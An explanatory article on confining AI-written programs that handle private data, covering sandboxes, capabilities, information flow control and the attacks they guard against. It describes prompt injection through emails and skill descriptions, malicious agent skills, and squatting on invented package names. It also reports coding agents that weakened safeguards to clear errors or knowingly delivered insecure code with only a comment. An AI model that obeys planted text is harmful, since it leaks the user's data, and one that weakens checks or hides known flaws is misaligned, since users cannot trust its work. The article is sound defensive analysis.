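# Running AI-written third-party programs on a user's private data: sandboxes, access limits and data tracking

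## What does it mean to let AI-written programs work on private data, and why is it hard?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a description in ordinary language into working software. Many of the programs people request are small and personal, such as a sorter for receipts or a summary of a year's medical bills, and they are useful only if they can read the user's mail, files and accounts. The user has usually not read the code and often could not judge it, and the model may have built part of it from components that strangers published. Running such a program safely is an old problem in computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The system gives a "borrowed program" access to data and makes sure that the program cannot release what it has read.

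An AI-composed program is one that a model wrote or assembled, usually without any person reading it before it runs. Third-party code is a broader category that includes all code whose author is neither the user nor the maker of the system that runs it, including any component that a model pulls in. The host is the system that holds the user's data and runs the program, and it may be a laptop, a phone or a private server under the user's control. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the program that limits what the program can read, change or send. It has to be outside the program because a check inside code that nobody has read can't be relied on.

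### The trip-budget program

Suppose a user returns from three weeks abroad and asks an AI model for a program that shows what the trip cost. The model writes it in about a minute. The program reads her bank statements and the booking emails from airlines and hotels, fetches exchange rates from a public internet service, converts each payment into her own currency and draws a chart. The model included a charting component by an author she has never heard of. She looks at the result, moves a dinner to another category, and may never open the program again.

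Several parties now have some influence over what happens to her statements, and she has more reason to trust some than others. She has to trust the host, because it already holds the data and enforces every restriction on the program. She can only partly trust the model. The company behind it has a reputation to protect, but *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can disclose private data to the wrong party without any attacker, by hallucinating or making a mistake. She knows nothing about the component's author, and although the component probably only draws charts, she has no way to tell. She doesn't know the operator of the exchange-rate service either, and although it contributes no code, it receives whatever the program sends with its request.

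The senders of her email are the easiest to overlook. The program looks for messages from airlines and hotels, but anyone who knows her address can send text to the same mailbox, and the program, or a model that helps it, may read that text too.

Designers can partly choose how many of these parties a system has to trust. Stanley and colleagues built GAAP, a system that runs an AI assistant's actions and checks each disclosure of personal data. They assumed that an attacker might influence the model, its provider and even the text of the user's own request. GAAP's users still have to trust the checking software and a public library that describes which parties see the data sent to each outside service. Every design requires trust in at least one party, even if it is only the maker of the host.

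### Lampson's confinement problem

Her problem is half a century older than the software that now causes it. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gave the first clear statement of it. A customer runs a service, a program that belongs to somebody else, on some input. Designers already knew how to restrict the service to data the customer had granted it, but Lampson saw that two things could still go wrong. The service might not do what its owner advertised, or it might leak the customer's input to its owner.

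A leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence the user can see. She can find an error in the trip budget by checking it against her statements. But if the program has copied those statements to someone's server, the chart looks the same as it would have otherwise, so she can't tell from a good result whether her data leaked.

Lampson set a strict standard: "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data". It applies even to programs built to leak, and even if some legitimate programs stop working as a result. The simplest rule that meets it is total isolation, under which a confined program cannot call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical because it would block even routine requests to the operating system, some of which can leak information through covert channels, which are channels not designed for communication. He instead proposed letting a confined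 program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. The operating system has to be trusted because there is nothing beneath it to confine it.

Lampson's replacement rule distinguishes between the outside pieces of the trip budget. The charting component runs on the host, so the host can confine it along with the rest of the program. The exchange-rate service runs on a computer elsewhere, so the host cannot confine it. The user must either trust the service's operator or make sure the requests contain nothing private. Keeping private information out of the requests is hard because even asking for the rate of the Thai baht on 14 March gives the operator a fair idea of where she was and when.

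### How browsers keep sites apart

Web browsers routinely run strangers' code, and they restrict it with a much coarser rule called the same-origin policy. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin by a web address's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port, the number that identifies one service on a machine. Two addresses share an origin only if all three match, so a shop and a bank have different origins, as do the encrypted and unencrypted versions of one site. A script can read what belongs to its own origin and, with few exceptions, nothing else. According to *Same Origin Policy*, a page by W3C, the web's main standards body, the policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

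The same-origin policy generally stops one origin from reading another's information but allows it to send information there. W3C explains that a browser that blocked all sending between sites would also block links between them, and there would be no web. The browser therefore protects private data by keeping it away from code from other origins. Once the data are inside an origin, the policy does little to stop code there from sending them elsewhere.

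Barth explains that when a page loads a script from somewhere else, the browser runs that script with all the page's privileges. If the trip-budget program were an ordinary web page with the bank statements loaded into it, the stranger's charting component could read every transaction and send it out, and the same-origin policy would not prevent it. The page also could not keep its own privileges while denying some of them to the component. Barth warns that such attempts fail because browsers do not isolate resources from one another within an origin.

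Permissions on phones and computers have the same weakness. A permission to read photos or mail controls whether an app receives the data, but not what the app does with it afterwards. Komoroske (2025) writes in *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet* that a user who grants access to photos is trusting whoever controls the app or site, "now and forever", to use the photos in any way and send them anywhere.

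### Komoroske's three-way constraint

Alex Komoroske worked at Google and Stripe before he co-founded the software company Common Tools. He argues that the designers of browsers and operating systems can support any two of untrusted code, sensitive data and network access, but never all three. He calls this the "iron triangle". Code that can read secrets and reach the network can send the secrets away, so anyone who allows both has to trust the code. In Every's *Transcript* of a podcast interview, Komoroske adds that "untrusted" means only that he has not decided whether to trust the code, which fits the trip-budget program.

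If the host gives the program the bank statements and emails but no network, the data stay where they are. The program can list the payments and draw the chart if the charting component is already on the host, but without exchange rates it cannot combine the baht, dong and dollars into the total the user asked for. If the program has the network but not the statements, it is as harmless as an ordinary web page, but it has nothing to add up unless the user types in her spending, and then it holds private data after all.

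The remaining choice is to grant both, but only to trusted code. In Komoroske's account, app stores work this way, with Apple reviewing each app and in effect deciding for everyone whether to trust it. Her bank's own app can qualify through such a review, but a program the AI has just written would first need someone competent to read it.

This is a good description of how safe systems have worked, but it is not a strict rule. Traditional desktop programs had all three, as Komoroske concedes in the interview, and people who installed them had to be more careful. Network access also comes in degrees. A host could download the full table of exchange rates every morning and give it to the program, which would then convert and total the user's payments without sending anything to anyone. Untrusted code would be working on sensitive data with the one part of network access that the task needed.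 The constraint is most restrictive where a system can only switch the whole connection on or off.

Komoroske concludes from this that people will stay with the company that already has their data if trying a newcomer's tool means trusting the newcomer completely. He expects AI assistants to strengthen that habit, because an assistant that sees only fragments of someone's life is not much help. He thinks rules attached to the data instead of to the app could break the triangle. His company is working on such technology, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

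### The lethal trifecta

A month before Komoroske's essay, the software developer Simon Willison published a similar warning about agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a mail search or a web browser. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises against ever combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Komoroske's warning also involves private data and a way to send it out, but it concerns code from strangers rather than text.

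Text is dangerous to an agent because the model can mistake text in the data it reads for instructions. Such text is called prompt injection, a term Willison coined. It works because the model receives the user's request and the material to process as one continuous sequence and cannot reliably tell which words it should obey.

Willison gives the example of a stranger's email that asks an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. He lists successful attacks of this type on products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab within a few weeks, and many earlier ones on other products. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which removes one of the three conditions. He has little faith in products that claim to detect the attacks, because a filter that catches 95 per cent of them still fails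 by the standards of web security.

Whether Willison's warning applies to the trip-budget program depends on whether a model reads the mail while the program runs. If the model is given only the user's request and does nothing after writing the code, a hostile email is just odd input to a routine that looks for an amount and a date. Komoroske's constraint still applies, because nobody has vetted the code. But booking emails come in many layouts, so the program may well pass each one to a model to pick out the price. A sentence in an email can then steer that model and affect any part of the program that relies on the model's output. An agent built entirely from well-reviewed code is exposed in the same way if it can both read its owner's mail and send messages. In any system that includes a model, text from outsiders can do much of what code from outsiders can do, so vetting the code is not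 enough.

Browsers with built-in agents raise both worries. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a report on tests by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes agents that act with the user's logins on every site and so carry data across the boundaries set by the same-origin policy. The firm proposes extending the policy to agents. An agent whose conversation contains material from one origin could send requests only to that origin, and it could send none once the conversation contains material from several. This rule would protect the user of the trip-budget program but break the program, which combines bank and mailbox data and then needs exchange rates from another source.

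### Many programs, one user each, no reviewer

The high cost of writing software used to limit this problem. A company built a program only if many people would use it, and such a program could repay the cost of a review. Cheap code generation removes that limit. Lovable, a service that builds applications from written descriptions, reported more than 100,000 new ones a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). ("Vibe coding" means letting a model write a whole application while the user only describes what it should do.) The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store took in roughly 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, against nearly 600,000 in all of 2025, while downloads grew by only 2 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store*. A typical new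 app therefore probably has fewer users than before, and so fewer people who might notice a problem.

Apple's app reviews are having trouble keeping up with submissions, though how much is disputed. Small (2026), in *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%*, cites a report that approval times had grown from 24 hours to as many as 30 days, while Apple replied that it handles 90 per cent of submissions within 48 hours. Neither figure matters for the trip budget, because nobody submits a program for review when they want it for one evening. Small reports that Apple also forbids apps to run downloaded code that changes what they do after review, and a program that a model writes on demand is hard to reconcile with that rule.

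Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90 per cent of the code, then audited a random sample of 200 that were live on the public internet. AI auditors searched for vulnerabilities, and human experts checked the candidates that passed automated tests. The team found at least one vulnerability in 91 per cent of the applications and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. One application, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer records. Better prompts and a security-minded coding agent reduced the number of flaws but did not eliminate them.

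These were public websites that anyone could attack, while a private program that runs once on its owner's laptop gives outsiders fewer ways in. The flaws were also mistakes, with no sign that anyone had planted them. Still, people routinely use AI-written code on real data without noticing serious faults in it, and that finding applies to the trip budget too.

### Sandboxes, capabilities and information flow control

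If nobody reads the program, whatever surrounds it has to protect the data. Some developers are optimistic about this. Jeremy Morrell, quoted in Willison (2026), hypothesizes that language models make application extensions cheap to write and that modern sandboxes make them cheap to run, with good security boundaries.

A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program to specified files, memory, system functions and network destinations. If the trip-budget program tries to go beyond those limits, the attempt fails, whether the model made a mistake or the component's author acted maliciously.

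A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in a stated way, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as a ticket. A program whose only capability is to read the March bank statement cannot open the April one.

Information flow control labels each piece of data with who may learn it or who may have influenced it, and carries those labels through every computation. Before any data leaves the program, the host checks its labels against the destination. If a request to the exchange-rate service contained a figure from the bank statement, the host would block it unless the user had allowed that service to learn the figure.

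## How can such a program do harm?

How much these guardrails would help with the trip budget depends on what goes wrong. The charting component's author might be hostile. An email might steer the model while it is writing the program. The model might make a mistake. Or the program might be correct but have access to far more than it needs.

A program that can read the user's statements may disclose them. If it can also write to her records, it may corrupt or delete them, and if it can use her accounts, it may act in her name, for example by sending an email or making a payment. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues), a security design for AI assistants that call third-party apps, considers an attacker who controls apps on the user's device. That attacker may want to expose private data, tamper with the work of other apps or stop the assistant from working. Honest mistakes and excessive access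 can do similar damage without an attacker.

### A component with a hostile author

The charting component needs only dates and amounts. But it runs inside the program, so unless the host separates the two, it can read whatever the program can, including the full statements and the booking emails. A hostile author would probably make it draw a working chart while sending the statements to an outside server. If the program can also write to the mailbox, the component could delete messages or send new ones. The user would see only the chart, but the registry that distributes the component and anyone who reviewed its code could have noticed the problem, and the host could have logged or blocked a connection to an unfamiliar address.

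The best recent evidence on how often this happens comes from agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. As with the charting component, strangers write skills and a model loads them on demand.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to identify 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each in an isolated container stocked with fake keys and recorded which files it opened and where it connected. Two researchers then manually examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the whole collection.

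That figure is a lower bound because the containers stopped each run after a minute. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as attacks, 93 per cent contained triggers that had not fired in that time. They judged that 1.9 per cent of the 413 were attacks they had missed. At that rate, there would be roughly 80 missed attacks among all the unconfirmed skills.

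About two thirds of the 157 malicious skills targeted passwords, keys or other credentials. One named "math-calculator" gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and one for handling email sent the attacker a blind copy of every message. A single actor was behind 54 per cent of the malicious skills. The plain-language instructions contained 84 per cent of the individual vulnerabilities, so a reviewer who read only the scripts would have missed them. The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them.

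The problem was much worse on ClawHub, the main marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub that the firm Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026. Within days, investigators had traced at least 1,184 of these skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole browser passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate of over 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of the marketplace.

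*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer confirmed malicious skills, 76 among 3,984 on ClawHub in early February. The researchers work for Snyk, a security firm that makes a scanner for skills. They confirmed each case by hand and did not have time to check everything the scanner had flagged. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 13.4 per cent of the skills, so 76 is probably well short of the true number. It found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh.

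The share of hostile skills ranges from under 0.2 per cent to about a fifth, depending on the marketplace and the method of counting. Where the model gets its components for the trip budget therefore matters a great deal. Popularity is some guide to safety, but it is easy to fake, and the attackers on ClawHub had inflated their download counts and ratings.

Marketplaces can catch some harmful skills. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub scans skills with virus signatures and an AI-assisted code analyser, but only after publication, which leaves the earliest users unprotected. Eight of the 76 skills Snyk had identified were still available when its report came out. Snyk also found that 2.9 per cent of ClawHub skills loaded code or instructions from outside addresses at run time. The author of such a skill can pass a review with harmless content and replace it later.

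### Package names that models invent

A model can also expose a user to malicious code by inventing the name of a component. Programs usually get their components, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails because the package does not exist. But an attacker can ask models thousands of programming questions, collect the names they invent and register malicious packages under them. The next program that tries to install a package by one of those names will install the attacker's code.

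In a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. According to Churilov's summary in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), they generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that invented packages averaged 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source ones, with 205,474 different invented names in total. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the study's overall rate as 19.7 per cent, which is close to the open-source average and so a poor guide to commercial models.

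In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, which is about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's open model now does as well as the closed models. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates because they counted some real packages as invented. The current figures come from checks against the live registries.

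Some models still recommend many packages that don't exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7 per cent of the Python packages recommended by eight models, some of them small and open, were invented. This matters for private data because someone who wants to keep her mail off a company's servers may well run a small open model on her own machine.

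So far, attackers seem to make little use of this route. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov collected, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries took it down. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and an attacker who managed to register one of those could reach users of every model in the study.

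Models also tend to accept a nonexistent package when the request names it. In one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek's model supplied an install command, a usage example and a security tip. Another model attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft. These results come from single prompts, so they don't establish an error rate.

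The host can check that a package's name exists before installing it, but that is not enough, because an attacker may have registered the name. The host would need a list of packages that somebody has vetted.

### Text that steers the model while it writes

Suppose a model has to write code that reads booking emails, and it opens a few from the user's mailbox to learn their format. One looks like a hotel confirmation but also contains an instruction that any software handling the booking must send the guest's payment records to a verification address. Planting such an instruction in text the model will read is called prompt injection. The model may follow the instruction by adding a short, sensibly named function that sends the user's payment records to that address.

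Even if the user deleted the email and no model ever read her mail again, the program would still send her statements every time it ran. The same trick could make the program act in her name, such as by replying to the "hotel" with her statements attached. Her mail provider might have filtered out the email, and a person reading the code might have questioned the address. The host could have refused the connection because nothing in her request called for it. The model is unlikely to detect the attack because it treated the sentence as a legitimate requirement.

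The closest evidence is about agents that use skills, not models that write programs from someone's mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7 per cent of ClawHub skills, and 9 per cent of the popular ones on skills.sh, bring in text that outsiders can write, such as web pages and forum posts. These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. Among the skills they confirmed as malicious, 91 per cent combined harmful code with prompt injection, which prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject. Attackers evidently think this is worth the effort, but the study did not measure how often it worked.

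The text can come from a component's description. Li and colleagues attacked IsolateGPT, a system that runs each app in its own isolated environment, and showed that a hostile app's description could manipulate the model's plan for the whole task. The charting component could therefore influence the rest of the trip-budget program before any of the component's code had run.

An email might only need to mention a package that supposedly reads this hotel's receipts, without giving any order. Models readily went along with the nonexistent npm package, so some would probably install whatever was registered under the name in the email.

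### Honest mistakes in generated code

The trip-budget program could do harm through ordinary mistakes, even with no attacker involved. It might read 3/4 as 4 March when the bank meant 3 April, or count a refunded hotel night as money spent. A step that removes duplicate booking emails might delete the only copy of one. The user can catch a wrong total by checking it against her statements, and she may eventually notice that an email is gone. She is much less likely to notice if the program sends the exchange-rate service the whole transaction, including the merchant, when the service needs only the currency and the date.

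An AI-written program may not even work correctly. *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 12 coding agents and 186 programming tasks. For one agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 57 per cent of the solutions worked, but only 11.8 per cent were secure. That model is now old, and the tasks were probably harder than adding up the cost of a holiday.

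Deng and colleagues audited 200 live AI-generated applications and found a vulnerability in nine out of ten. They did not test the other 8,841 in their collection, most of which had no working public address. Mawson also cites this figure, but applies it to all of the more than 9,000 applications.

The causes of the flaws are more useful for the trip budget. Deng and colleagues traced 55 per cent of them to security requirements that nobody had stated, such as checking input before using it. A program without such a check usually looks fine to its user. Another 8 per cent appeared when the agent fixed a visible error by weakening a safeguard. In one application, the login code accepted users without checking a password because the agent had left that step for later. Another application called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling let it keep storing secrets without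 effective encryption.

The team tested whether newer models repeat these mistakes by taking 70 of the flaws, restoring each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asking an agent to do the same task again. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 25.7 per cent of runs, the stronger Sol in 26.2 per cent and the weaker Luna in 39.5 per cent. Asking for code that was "ready for production" brought Terra's rate down to 11.0 per cent, while a prompt full of technical instructions raised it to 45.7 per cent. These tasks had all produced flaws before, so the rates do not apply to programming in general.

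In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent explicitly recognized the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A warning inside the code doesn't help someone who never opens it.

Another widely repeated figure, that 170 of 1,645 apps built with Lovable had critical flaws, is harder to interpret. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* takes it from the security researcher Taimur Khan, who credits a scan by another, unnamed researcher. The article does not explain what was tested or which flaws were considered critical. The scan may have been for exposed databases, since an official vulnerability record that Deng and colleagues cite describes weak database rules behind Lovable sites that let outsiders access user data.

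Khan examined one education app that Lovable had showcased and found 16 flaws. The central flaw was a reversed login check that blocked logged-in users and admitted people who had not logged in, exposing more than 18,000 user records. Lovable told reporters that it offers a free security scan before publication, but developers decide whether to act on the results.

### Which findings carry over to a private program

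Most of these figures describe websites, where the main danger is that a stranger can reach other people's data. Faulty access controls and logins account for 43 per cent of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found. The trip-budget program has one user and no login, so most of those flaws cannot occur in it if it runs only on her own machine. If the Lovable scan did count exposed databases, its result does not apply to her program either.

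Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, found 434 exploitable flaws in a handful of AI-written apps, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. The most common kind, with 93 cases, let an attacker exhaust a server's resources. This flaw doesn't apply to a private program on a laptop, because outsiders have no server to overload.

The evidence is more mixed on injection flaws, which let hostile input run as code or as a database command. The trip-budget program takes input from outsiders through the mailbox, so a booking email could carry a script that runs when the program displays the hotel's name beside the chart. Deng and colleagues found injection flaws in 54 per cent of their applications, whereas Xint expected many and found hardly any. Xint thinks this is because the models have improved, but it tested very few apps.

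The habits that led to these flaws are more likely to apply to private programs than the flaw counts are. A model that leaves out unstated requirements or hides failures on a website can do the same in a private program. Short programs also don't seem to be safer per line. In Deng and colleagues' sample, applications of up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.22 in the largest applications, although only 15 applications were in the smaller group. None of these studies measured how often generated programs miscount, overwrite or delete their owners' data, which are the more likely harms here.

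The findings on skills and packages apply more directly, because those attacks run on the user's own machine, often with all her privileges, and need no public website. But skills and code packages mostly serve programmers, and attackers have mainly tried to steal credentials. It is unclear how hard they would try to steal records of holiday spending, though access to a mailbox would be valuable to them if it contained password-reset links.

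A private program can also easily become public. If the user builds her budget program on a service such as Lovable and sends a friend the link, the program is a website with access to her bank data, and the findings about websites apply to it in full.

### A correct program with more access than it needs

A program can have more access than it needs even if the component is honest, no email interferes and the code has no mistakes. For example, it may need three weeks of bank transactions and perhaps thirty emails, but the host may have given it ten years of statements and the whole mailbox, with permission to send and delete. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of who started it, whether or not its task requires it.

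A program with more access than it needs can disclose private data even when it works as designed. For example, if it sends every email from March to an outside model to look for prices, it also sends any letter from the user's doctor that arrived that month. More often, the extra access does no harm until something else fails, and then it makes the damage worse. A hostile component limited to three weeks of transactions can leak only those transactions, whereas access to the whole mailbox would also let it reset the user's passwords.

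*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills and flagged 26.1 per cent as having at least one vulnerability. It found that 11.8 per cent contained patterns that could raise a skill's access beyond its stated purpose. The scanner could not distinguish malicious skills from carelessly written ones, and it also flagged legitimate security tools. A later study by Liu, Chen and colleagues drew on the same two registries and confirmed only 0.16 per cent of skills as malicious. That figure is certainly too low, but the gap is so wide that most of the flagged skills are probably carelessly written or merely powerful.

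The earlier study describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill can then do. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this gap with a skill called GIF Creator, which looked like an image converter but could download and run ransomware, which locks a user's files until the user pays. Converting an image takes little more than reading one file and writing another. But once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

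Attackers rarely need to request extra access, because a skill typically starts with all the user's privileges. Only four of the 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 malicious skills involved asking for excessive permissions. Snyk found that 8.7 per cent of skills on ClawHub had direct access to bank accounts, trading platforms or payment systems, so a bug or an injected instruction in one of these skills could spend the user's money even if the skill itself was not malicious.

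The user can notice excess access only when she approves the program, and a request to "read and manage your email" gives her little idea of what access the budget requires. The component's author and the model's maker may never learn what she granted. The host can spot excess access more easily because it can compare the access it gave the program with the files and messages the program opened.

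## What does a sandbox stop, and what does it leave open?

A host can limit a program only if the program's requests pass through something the host controls. On every modern computer, a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach the disk or the network card. It does this using a fixed set of requests called system calls. Sandbox designs differ mainly in what handles those calls.

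To read the March bank statement, the trip-budget program makes a call to the kernel, naming the file. The kernel finds the file, checks that the person who started the program may read it, and returns a handle that the program uses to read the contents. To get an exchange rate, the program makes a call to connect to the rate service's address and then writes its request into the connection. Without a sandbox, the kernel checks little more than who started the program, so it would also let the program open ten years of statements and connect to any address on the internet.

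### Filters in the shared kernel

The lightest sandboxes leave the program on the computer's ordinary kernel and add checks there. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp do it on Linux. Before the program starts, bubblewrap builds a private view of the file system containing only the folders the host has selected, so the program can't open an old statement because the file isn't there. Seatbelt and Landlock leave the file in place, but the kernel blocks the program from opening it because no rule permits it. Seccomp filters system calls and can block the ones a program has no reason to make.

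The network request is harder to control. Landlock can restrict a program to certain port numbers, but the exchange-rate service and an attacker's server probably both use the standard port for encrypted web traffic, so something has to check the destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the company does this in Claude Code, its programming agent. The sandboxed program's only network connection is a local one to a proxy, a relay that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares each requested domain with a list and asks the user about new ones.

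*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that checks network destinations at the system call. When the program tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor process. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the permitted destinations and, if it matches, opens the connection itself. It never lets the original call continue, because another part of the program could change the address after the check. It also looks up each permitted host name only once, at the start, so that nobody can redirect the program by later pointing the name at a different machine.

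On a laptop, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, while Docker, the most common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock in total. (A container packages a program with its own files and settings but normally shares the host's kernel.) Checking each network message raised a round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which no user would notice. Sandlock also passed all ten tests of whether it allowed and blocked the right actions. This shows that the rules take effect, but nobody was trying to break them, and Wang works for the company that publishes the tool.

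In all of these sandboxes, the program still makes system calls to the host's own kernel, and a bug in any call that the filters permit could let it take control of the whole machine. Permitting fewer calls would reduce this risk, but some programs would stop working. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 15 different system calls for a trivial Linux program and 224 for a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular Linux version. If nobody knows in advance what the model will write, the filters have to permit many of these calls.

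### A second kernel

gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts another kernel between the program and the real one. This second kernel, the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When the trip-budget program tries to open the March statement, the call goes to the Sentry and never reaches the host's kernel. As gVisor's *Security Model* explains, the Sentry normally cannot open files on the host either, although one setting relaxes this. It requests the file from a companion process called the Gofer, which manages the files the host has made available and returns a handle.

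To fetch the exchange rate, the Sentry's own network code assembles the data packets and writes them to a virtual network card. gVisor does not control where those packets may go, so the host has to set that policy outside the sandbox.

According to gVisor's introduction to its security, an attacker would need to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, to take over the machine. The main drawback is that a program cannot use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks.

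A virtual machine goes further by giving the program its own complete operating system. When the program opens the statement, the kernel of that system, called the guest kernel, reads it from a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, does the actual read from a file that the host has attached as the disk. Network packets leave through a virtual network card in much the same way. Even with full control of the guest kernel, malicious code can reach only what the host has attached, unless it also exploits a flaw in the monitor or the hardware.

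Virtual machines typically take seconds to start, which is a long time for a program that may run for less than a second. Amazon built Firecracker to start them faster. Agache and colleagues removed support for old devices, USB, graphics and anything else that a short server program doesn't need. Their monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor. A Firecracker machine starts running its program in under 125 milliseconds and has a memory overhead of less than 5 megabytes. A blog summary of the paper, also titled *Firecracker* (2020), gives overheads of 3 megabytes for Firecracker and 131 for QEMU. Amazon has used Firecracker since 2018 to run its customers' code on shared servers.

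Security engineers generally consider virtual machines the strongest of these designs. gVisor's developers call them the gold standard but argue that virtualization hardware alone does not make a system safer, because the code that imitates disks and other devices can also have exploitable bugs. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, a study of sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on which attacks the user is worried about.

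### Code that has no system calls to make

A host can also run the program in a language that gives it no direct access to system calls. JavaScript has no built-in instruction for opening a file. The browser or server that runs the script supplies such functions and can leave some out. WebAssembly, a compact format that programs in many languages can be compiled to, works similarly. A WebAssembly module can compute within its own block of memory and call only the functions the host gives it. To read the March statement, the trip-budget program would call a function the host had written, such as "get March transactions".

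Cloudflare, which runs other companies' code on its servers, sells a sandbox of this kind for AI-written programs. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, describes how each program gets its own isolate, an instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. They report that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a container needs hundreds of each. The host can block all network access, or it can pass every web request to a function it chooses, which can inspect, change or block the request. The engineers acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in the software behind virtual machines, so Cloudflare adds further layers of protection. Using its service would also send the bank data to Cloudflare, although a host could run isolates on the user's own machine.

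The trip budget also has to show its chart, and AI-generated interfaces are commonly displayed in a sandboxed frame, which is a web page inside another page. The browser treats the frame as belonging to no site, so the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the surrounding page or that page's stored data. Scripts in the frame run only if the surrounding page permits them. The surrounding page sends the frame the transactions it needs as a message, rather than letting it read the bank statement itself.

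To stop the frame from sending data out, the host adds a content security policy, which lists the addresses a page may connect to or load scripts, images and other material from. The browser blocks any such request to an address not on the list. The policy must cover images because a script can put a bank balance in an image's address, then send it to an attacker's server by requesting the image. If the list is empty, the charting component can still draw, but all these requests fail. A script can also leak data by sending the frame to a new address, so the outer page needs its own rule about where its frames may go.

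### How the designs compare

The table covers both these designs and ordinary containers. The start-up times come from different machines and mostly from the systems' own developers.

| Design | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | Extra memory | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp) | The kernel, apart from what the rules block | About 5 ms for Sandlock (Wang and Zheng) | Little, as there is no second kernel | Short commands on the user's own computer |
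| Ordinary container | The kernel | Hundreds of ms (Varda and colleagues) | Hundreds of MB (Varda and colleagues) | Software with many components |
| gVisor | The kernel, but only through the Sentry | About 200 ms (Wang and Zheng) | Some, for the Sentry | Many people's programs on shared servers |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and a small monitor | Under 125 ms (Agache and colleagues) | Under 5 MB (Agache and colleagues) | Hostile code that needs a full Linux system |
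| Full virtual machine | The hardware and a larger monitor | Typically seconds (Agache and colleagues) | 131 MB for QEMU | Desktop work that needs a strong boundary |
| JavaScript isolate or WebAssembly module | The language engine, often within one process | A few ms for an isolate (Varda and colleagues) | A few MB for an isolate (Varda and colleagues) | Small programs that use only functions the host provides |
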